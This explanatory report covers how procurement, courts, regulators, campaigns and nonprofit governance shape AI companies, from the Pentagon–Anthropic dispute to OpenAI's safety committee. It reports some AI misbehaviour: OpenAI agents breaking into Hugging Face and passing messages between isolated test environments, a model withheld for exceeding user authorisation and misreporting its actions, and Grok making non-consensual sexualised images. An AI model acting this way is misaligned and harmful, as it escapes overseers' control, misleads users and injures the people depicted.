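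Hegseth had a reasonable point, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and an officer in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to consult a vendor's terms. But "lawful" partly depends on policies the Pentagon writes for itself, so the department can change the limit whenever it wants.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either bar it from defence work by labelling it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced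 that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off access within days.

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary could sabotage a military system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a system already in use. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded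 a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that this law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" software. The majority held that the government need not show malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory send updates. The court also found that Hegseth acted because the negotiations failed, not because of anything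 Anthropic said in public.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the May hearing, he had stressed that the AI the military needs in three months will be totally different from today's. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

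Katsas's argument is stronger for future models than for those already installed, which Anthropic cannot alter. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and every AI supplier could build something unwelcome into its next one. On this reading, almost any vendor could count as a supply chain risk, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would be one too. The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts, but not why they reached opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive.

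### Where the dispute stood in early December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

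Meanwhile, the designation remains in effect. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and end it if the Pentagon tells them to.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two bans in the court record. He also said the military does not use Claude for "war activities".

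Other parts of the US government are still Anthropic customers. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its Mythos 5.2 model to public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government. The teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme, so in this case the seller decides which government buyers qualify.

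### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract language is looser. It allows use for "all lawful purposes", and its ban on the system independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

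OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it, but in the published text only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is dated. After criticism that the terms were vague, described by The Intercept (2026), OpenAI announced additions on 2 March. Under these, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through purchased personal data, and agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" could still allow the system to be used on information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else.

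OpenAI kept practical controls that Anthropic lacked. It runs the model in the cloud, decides which safety filters apply, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had firmer wording but no means of enforcing it. Which arrangement protects people better depends on whether OpenAI would block a use the Pentagon considers lawful, after seeing what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Google's terms reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose". In July the Office of Senator Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in these contracts. The Pentagon's influence, which was towards fewer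 restrictions, belongs in the third row of the scale because Anthropic gave up most of its limits and other laboratories accepted the "lawful use" formula.

### How much one customer matters

A rough measure of a buyer's bargaining power is its share of the supplier's revenue. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $25 million a quarter, less than 2% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when the agreement began. A year later, quarterly revenue was $17 billion and the same contract would have been about 0.15% of it, so losing the contract would have had little effect on Anthropic's revenue.

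The greater threat was that the government would drive away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. The company made that estimate for a lawsuit, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures. An ordinary buyer cannot threaten a supplier's other sales in this way. Even so, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, while the designation was still in force.

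Chicago spent about $49 million on ShotSpotter between 2018 and early 2024, or roughly $9 million a year. The supplier, SoundThinking, had revenue of about $93 million in 2023, so the city provided nearly a tenth of it. That share was about five times the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue, although Chicago spent less than a tenth as much as the Pentagon. A buyer can have even more influence over a smaller supplier. For example, a town that pays €300,000 a year to a firm with €1 million in revenue provides 30% of the firm's income, and could probably get a feature changed just by asking.

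Buying from a small supplier carries the risk that it will go out of business. The Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot built by the startup AllHere, in March 2024. By June AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline after paying about $3 million.

The share of revenue also doesn't measure how badly the buyer needs the product. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

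### What a contract cannot reach

A contract binds the seller only towards the buyer, so a purchasing condition normally changes only the version that buyer uses. The June export control, by contrast, led Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone. Claude Gov is a separate version with its own policy, so nothing the Pentagon negotiated for it changed what the public gets. Microsoft was an exception when it extended its new privacy terms worldwide. Companies are most likely to extend a change to all customers when keeping two versions would cost more than changing the main one.

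Contracts also don't cover staff who use consumer tools on their own. If a social worker pastes a family's case notes into a free chatbot on her phone, the consumer terms apply, not her employer's clauses on data and audit. An employer can block a website on its own network, as the US Department of Homeland Security set out to do with Claude, but not on private phones. Giving staff an approved tool that works well would probably prevent more of this than a ban.

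A buyer may not know which AI it is using, even on official systems. Contractors had built Claude into their products to varying degrees. Their trade associations told the San Francisco court that members had no clear guidance on work Claude had helped produce.

### Strict terms and small bidders

Every requirement costs money to meet, and a company like Microsoft can spread that cost over thousands of customers, while a startup can't. The objection that strict terms will leave only the largest vendors able to bid is therefore partly right. Sinha's account of identity systems and the 18-month vetting that Anthropic went through for classified work both support it.

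But the Pentagon dropped the usage limits from its contracts and still ended up mostly with very large companies. Of its eight suppliers, only Reflection is a young startup. For classified work, the need for security clearance and computing capacity is probably a much bigger barrier to small firms than ethical conditions are. Promising not to train on pupils' essays costs a small firm no more than it costs Google, and perhaps less. But a small firm can't easily afford the certificates, audits and insurance that buyers ask for as proof.

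A buyer can therefore keep its bans and reduce the paperwork. It can run the tests itself, pay for the audit, or accept other evidence in place of a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers can also share documents. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started, gives American local governments a common questionnaire for AI vendors, and the EU has model contract clauses with a lighter version for less risky systems. Small towns don't have the staff for testing, so they would have to pool the work or ask a national body to do it.

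Public buyers should keep some requirements even if fewer companies can then bid. If only one company can show that its reading tutor understands children with speech impairments, a school gains little from attracting more bidders whose products don't.

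## Campaigns, lawsuits and regulators after release

Public buyers set their terms before they sign a contract, but people who never chose a product, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator, can usually act only once it is in use. First, someone documents a harm, for instance with a test, a leaked file or screenshots of a conversation. Journalists and campaigners publicise it, and a victim or an advocacy group complains to a regulator or sues. The company then changes the product, leaves the market or waits.

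A company often loses least by waiting, because an investigation can take years while the product keeps earning money. Waiting is riskier when a regulator can order the company to stop immediately and contest the order later. In the United States, it is also riskier once a judge lets a lawsuit go ahead, because the company then has to hand over internal documents and its managers may have to testify under oath.

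### Facial recognition and the police

In February 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. On 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, the programs misjudged the sex of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

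Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a second test in January 2019. The three companies named in the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the test, misjudged 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Nobody had tested those two earlier, so they may have been improving as well, but the gap suggests that naming companies led them to reduce their errors.

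In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Amazon was marketing its face recognition software, Rekognition, to police forces. That July the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. Amazon objected to the settings the ACLU had used and kept selling the software to police. In 2019 some shareholders proposed halting the sales, and 2.4% of votes supported the proposal.

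On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using Rekognition's face matching for a year, to give Congress time to write rules. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed its use. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021.

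No court or regulator ordered any of this. The research had given critics a measured fault to point to, and the ACLU's documents had given them a target. Amazon still held out for two years, then gave way after about two weeks of protests. The promises also required fairly little change, since Microsoft said it had not been selling to American police. Amazon's and Microsoft's decisions belong in the third row of the scale of influence, a change in terms of use, and IBM's withdrawal of a product in the last.

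Police forces continued to use other suppliers, such as Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise, which covered general-purpose products and mass surveillance.

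Lawsuits have produced narrower limits that are harder to abandon. The ACLU sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States or, for five years, to any public body in Illinois. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of a false facial recognition match. His 2024 settlement with the city forbids officers to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

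### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected to the breach, the lack of a stated legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, ChatGPT's false statements about people, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

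The Garante then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to reopen ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. The company publicly explained how it used personal data for training. People in Europe could now object to such use, even if they had never opened ChatGPT, and ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them. Italian users had to confirm their age. That week OpenAI gave users worldwide a way to keep their conversations out of training. The Italian order may have sped this up, but OpenAI did not say so.

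The publicity came from the fault, and nearly all the remaining effect came from legal power. Researchers had raised similar objections to training data for years, and no company had closed a service over them. The sequence of events is as clear as in the case of Anthropic's Fable. On the scale, the Italian order caused a four-week stop in one country and then a change in terms.

The Garante finished its investigation in December 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine the following March. By then the Garante also had less power over the company. In 2023 OpenAI had no European headquarters, so any national regulator in the EU could act against it without the others. It has since set one up in Dublin, which makes the Irish authority the lead regulator for its conduct from then on.

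Other companies have responded differently to the Garante. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risks to children. That month its maker, Luka, cut off erotic conversations for users everywhere, without saying that the order was the reason. Many customers were distressed, and within weeks Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before the change. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

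When the Garante questioned the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek had fewer reasons than OpenAI to negotiate, because its chatbot was free and it had no paying subscribers in Europe.

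### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. On 22 October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. Character.AI announced new protections the same day, including a message that directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. Two Texas families sued on 9 December, and three days later the company announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers.

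In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech. More families sued in September. That year, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, posed as children on the service for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies in September. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and on 28 October two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The next day Character.AI, citing news reports and questions from regulators, announced that from 25 November nobody under 18 could hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

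The change belongs in the third row of the scale, because it concerns who may use the product and for what. Litigation probably contributed most, because it made the harm public, in detail and under a mother's name, and each early safety measure came within days of a lawsuit. But the company took the largest step only when a ban looked possible, without an order from any court or regulator. It said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could afford the step. How well the step works depends on how well the company can tell a 15-year-old from an adult.

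Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the families. The settlements spared the families a trial but left undecided whether a chatbot is a product whose maker is liable for its defects, so the next family to sue will have to argue that again. Other companies have still responded to lawsuits. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT within five weeks of being sued in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died.

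### Grok and the "nudification" scandal

"Nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The best-known early one, DeepNude, went offline in June 2019, a day after a journalist at Motherboard wrote about it, and copies soon spread. The operators of later services hid behind companies that were hard to trace. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered one of these services, Clothoff, to stop processing Italians' data in October 2025, its operator was registered in the British Virgin Islands.

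Campaigners had pressed for action for years, with limited success. Then Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began doing something similar in public for anyone who asked. Reuters reported on 3 January 2026 that it was producing a flood of nearly nude images of real people, including minors. Two days later, AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 of Grok's images. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to an AI model that estimated their ages.

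Regulators reacted unusually fast, as *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records day by day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, demanded an explanation on 5 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

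Press coverage and legal power together brought about this change. Reuters had made the harm hard to ignore, and within a week two countries had shown that they would block the product. Lawsuits can't explain the change, because the best-known one came after the announcement. The larger research estimates also came too late. On 22 January, the New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over a few days, or 41%, had probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million, including images of men and children. These estimates mattered more for the law that followed.

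X's change belongs in the third row, but it was incomplete. The new limits applied to what Grok posted publicly on X. Nine Reuters journalists tested the chatbot again after the change, and *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it still made sexualized images of people, even when the journalists warned it that those people did not consent. Some of the abuse had become harder to see, and it was never confined to Grok. Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wrote that X had blocked the group's research into other AI-made sexual images on the network (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

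Nine months later, Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* showed that formal enforcement can be slow. Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law, and X would have the right to reply to any provisional finding. Ofcom could not investigate how the separate Grok app created the images, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots.

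Ofcom had no clear power over the app, but it got changes by asking xAI, which had by then become SpaceXAI. The company also owned X, which Ofcom could fine. SpaceXAI stopped people from using the app to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It later blocked pornographic images for users in Britain and stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with them.

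### The EU ban

The European Union could act through a bill already under way, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that in March 2026, two months after the scandal, members of the Parliament added a ban on "nudifier" systems to it. Negotiators agreed the text on 7 May, the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

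Sergey Lagodinsky, one of its architects, said he had wanted to target the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms, because the Commission had not dealt with the problem well enough. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which quotes him, also mentions a German study that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to pornographic deepfakes. This probably helped, since lawmakers rarely have colleagues among a technology's victims.

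Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to European Parliament Research. For general-purpose products it is a conditional one. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the law forbids companies to offer two sorts of system:

- one whose purpose is to make realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material
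- one that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do so, if it lacks reasonable safeguards

Companies are still allowed to develop a model that can make such images. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Companies must also respond when people report a way round these safeguards. For example, if users found that an image editor rejected the word "undress" but obeyed a euphemism, the company would have to fix that. People who use any system to make such images also break the law.

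The ban on non-consensual images covers only depictions of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. The law expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are not visible. Many of the images that caused the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not cover them, although data protection and criminal law might. X's own limit on revealing clothing is stricter than the new law, so X could relax it without breaking the ban.

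Enforcement will be uneven at first. By the June vote, only eight member states had named authorities to enforce the ban, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would deter X far more than the operator of an untraceable website. The Commission seems to have anticipated this problem. On the first day of the ban, it asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Anonymous developers can ignore the Commission, but they still need app stores, search engines or advertisements to find customers.

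In its first days, the ban had not visibly removed any product, so it belongs in the first row for now. It was also a mixed result for campaigners, because digital rights groups opposed the rest of the same law, including the postponement, and lost.

### The 2023 letter calling for a pause

One of the most famous campaigns about AI had almost no effect on what companies did. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including well-known AI researchers, but no laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched xAI that July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter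 and did not present this as a concession.

The signatories had far more public attention than the Garante did, but they had nothing to threaten anyone with. The harm they feared had not happened yet, so there was no victim who could sue and no broken law to report. They also asked competitors to stop together, and each company could reasonably expect the others to continue. The letter probably helped put AI on governments' agendas later that year, but it still belongs in the first row of the scale.

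### Harms that are hard to document

Each of the four successful cases involved a harm that is easy to understand (a false arrest, a dead child or a fake nude) and a particular person who could come forward and describe what happened. Many harms from AI are not like this. If ShortList, the imaginary hiring tool, ranked older applicants too low, each of them would receive an ordinary rejection and have no reason to suspect the software. Only someone with access to thousands of decisions could find the pattern.

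Campaigners often can't get that access. In mid-2024 Argentina's government set up a unit to use AI for security, including social media surveillance. Several organisations filed freedom of information requests to find out how it worked, but the government did not answer, according to a consultant cited in CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. The campaign failed at the first step because nobody could document a harm to publicise.

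In a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, only 17% of responding organisations were trying to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated, and about a third said they would like to. Asked what prevents oversight, 45% named secrecy about when and how institutions use AI, and 38% named secrecy about how the systems work. Others lacked money or expertise, or feared retaliation from their governments. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, said there is plenty of funding for people who want to help build AI safely, but almost none for those who ask whether a police force or welfare office needs AI at all.

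### Consulting people before release

All of these campaigns began after someone had been hurt or the product was already in use. Companies could instead consult the people a system will affect while the system can still be changed, as many guidelines tell them to. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examined whether they do.

The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies, governments and campaign groups, to find out what consultation is supposed to achieve. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted it to shift some power over decisions to the people affected, and 22 wanted it to reveal risks earlier. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially, asking most questions about one real system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

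Companies mainly consulted their customers. About 58% of respondents had involved typical users. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public. Similarly, 11% had involved people who are affected by a system without using it, such as job applicants ranked by a program, although 32% said their system affected such people. Expecting a system to affect a group made no statistically significant difference to whether developers consulted that group.

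Their reasons were commercial too. The most common, given by 58%, was to understand people's needs, and only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Most consultation involved trying out prototypes or testing whether the product was easy to use, after the developers had decided what it was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. One had warned managers of serious risks to a vulnerable group, and summarised their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

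The sample was small and mostly British and male. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through a paid survey platform, and few if any are likely to work on frontier models. People who answer a survey about consultation probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice may be worse. The answers were also self-reported, and nobody checked them against company records.

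Kallina and colleagues conclude that companies are unlikely to change this by themselves, and they see law as the most effective way to make them. In their survey, the 28% who consulted people to meet legal requirements ranked that among their most important reasons. They suggest that companies should have to assess a system's impact at the start and report how they agreed its purpose with the people it would affect. A company could still consult people and ignore what they said, but if someone later sued, the plaintiff's lawyer would look in the report for warnings that managers had dismissed.

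## Nonprofit owners and publicly built models

An institution that owns a laboratory or trains a model itself can decide on the release directly, whereas buyers, campaigners and regulators have to persuade or force a company to change its plans. OpenAI answers to a charity, at least on paper. Universities and research institutes in France, Switzerland and the United States have trained language models that anyone can download for free.

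### OpenAI before and after 2025

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research with everyone. Training models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the control of the nonprofit's board. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times that sum, but got no seat on the board.

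In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees and the main investor could have taken the business elsewhere.

In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless it became a more ordinary company. OpenAI's first plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit and left it as a rich charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object because they supervise charities. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The company completed the restructuring that October.

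The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose investors own ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring. It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and its rights to further shares were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. Nearly all the Foundation's wealth therefore depends on the company it is supposed to restrain. A launch that raises OpenAI's value also gives the Foundation more money for medical research.

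### The attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for a set of commitments. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half. The commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and in a similar Delaware statement. Four of them bear directly on releases:

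- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
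- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend all meetings of the company's board.

The committee's power to halt a release is unusually strong because it doesn't have to show that a model crossed a risk threshold. If OpenAI's tests put a new model just below the "critical" level for cyberattacks, its Preparedness Framework might allow a launch, but the committee could still refuse.

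Other conditions concern state oversight. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for its special shares. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, and that the nonprofit must have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board.

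The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", and the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could, for example, reject a military contract. The mission is also short on detail. Mint reported that a scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed that OpenAI's tax form for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. The memorandum ties directors to the version in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could argue in good faith that a fast release serves that aim.

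Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners, had urged the states to intervene. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the settlement contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

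### Whether the committee has used its power

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Soon after the restructuring, he said it could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were ready. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

Kolter answered the question in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon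 Musk* (2026).

These delays belong in the last row of the scale of influence, which covers changes in timing and stops. Kolter's testimony helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that its charitable purpose had become a sham. But he was under oath, and he gave a specific number that other witnesses could have contradicted. Nobody has said which models were delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevented a serious danger or asked for a few more days of testing.

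OpenAI's public accounts of later delays don't mention the committee. In late September 2026 the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on keeping to what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November description of its review process, says staff decisions "may be" overseen by the committee. That wording is looser than an approval right, though OpenAI may only have meant that the committee doesn't look at every small decision. Staff may also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because they expected the committee to object.

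The Hugging Face incident is a harder test, because the committee's job includes reviewing how OpenAI develops its models as well as how it releases them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but staff had noticed as early as May that agents in supposedly separate test environments were leaving one another messages. On 27 June employees linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests and concluded that they did not have to stop the tests. OpenAI has asked the committee to oversee the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told it about the earlier signs. The committee can do little with its approval right if it learns of problems from the news.

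### Part-time directors with two jobs

The committee consists of directors who have other jobs. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

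The OpenAI Foundation can afford to hire its own safety researchers. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it promised at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty researchers at $1 million a year each would cost 2% of $1 billion. The memorandum also requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable services and staff free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore ask for its own testers, and the company could not easily refuse.

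The directors may be the larger problem. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment published a year after the settlement, reports that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors sat only on the Foundation's board. The other nine also direct the company, so if the Foundation overruled it, they would be overruling themselves. The assessment also lists business ties. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. None of this shows that anyone made a bad safety decision, and directors who know the business well may ask better questions. But the conditions let the company's board decide which directors count as independent.

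Paul Christiano is the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. He joined it and the safety committee on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for such an appointment. He is an AI safety researcher who led safety work at the US government's testing institute and, before that, was one of Anthropic's trustees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that there is a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make that risk acceptable. His appointment suggests that the board did not want a quiet committee. He also wants AI developers to be judged by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard the committee's own record does not yet meet.

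### California's lawsuit

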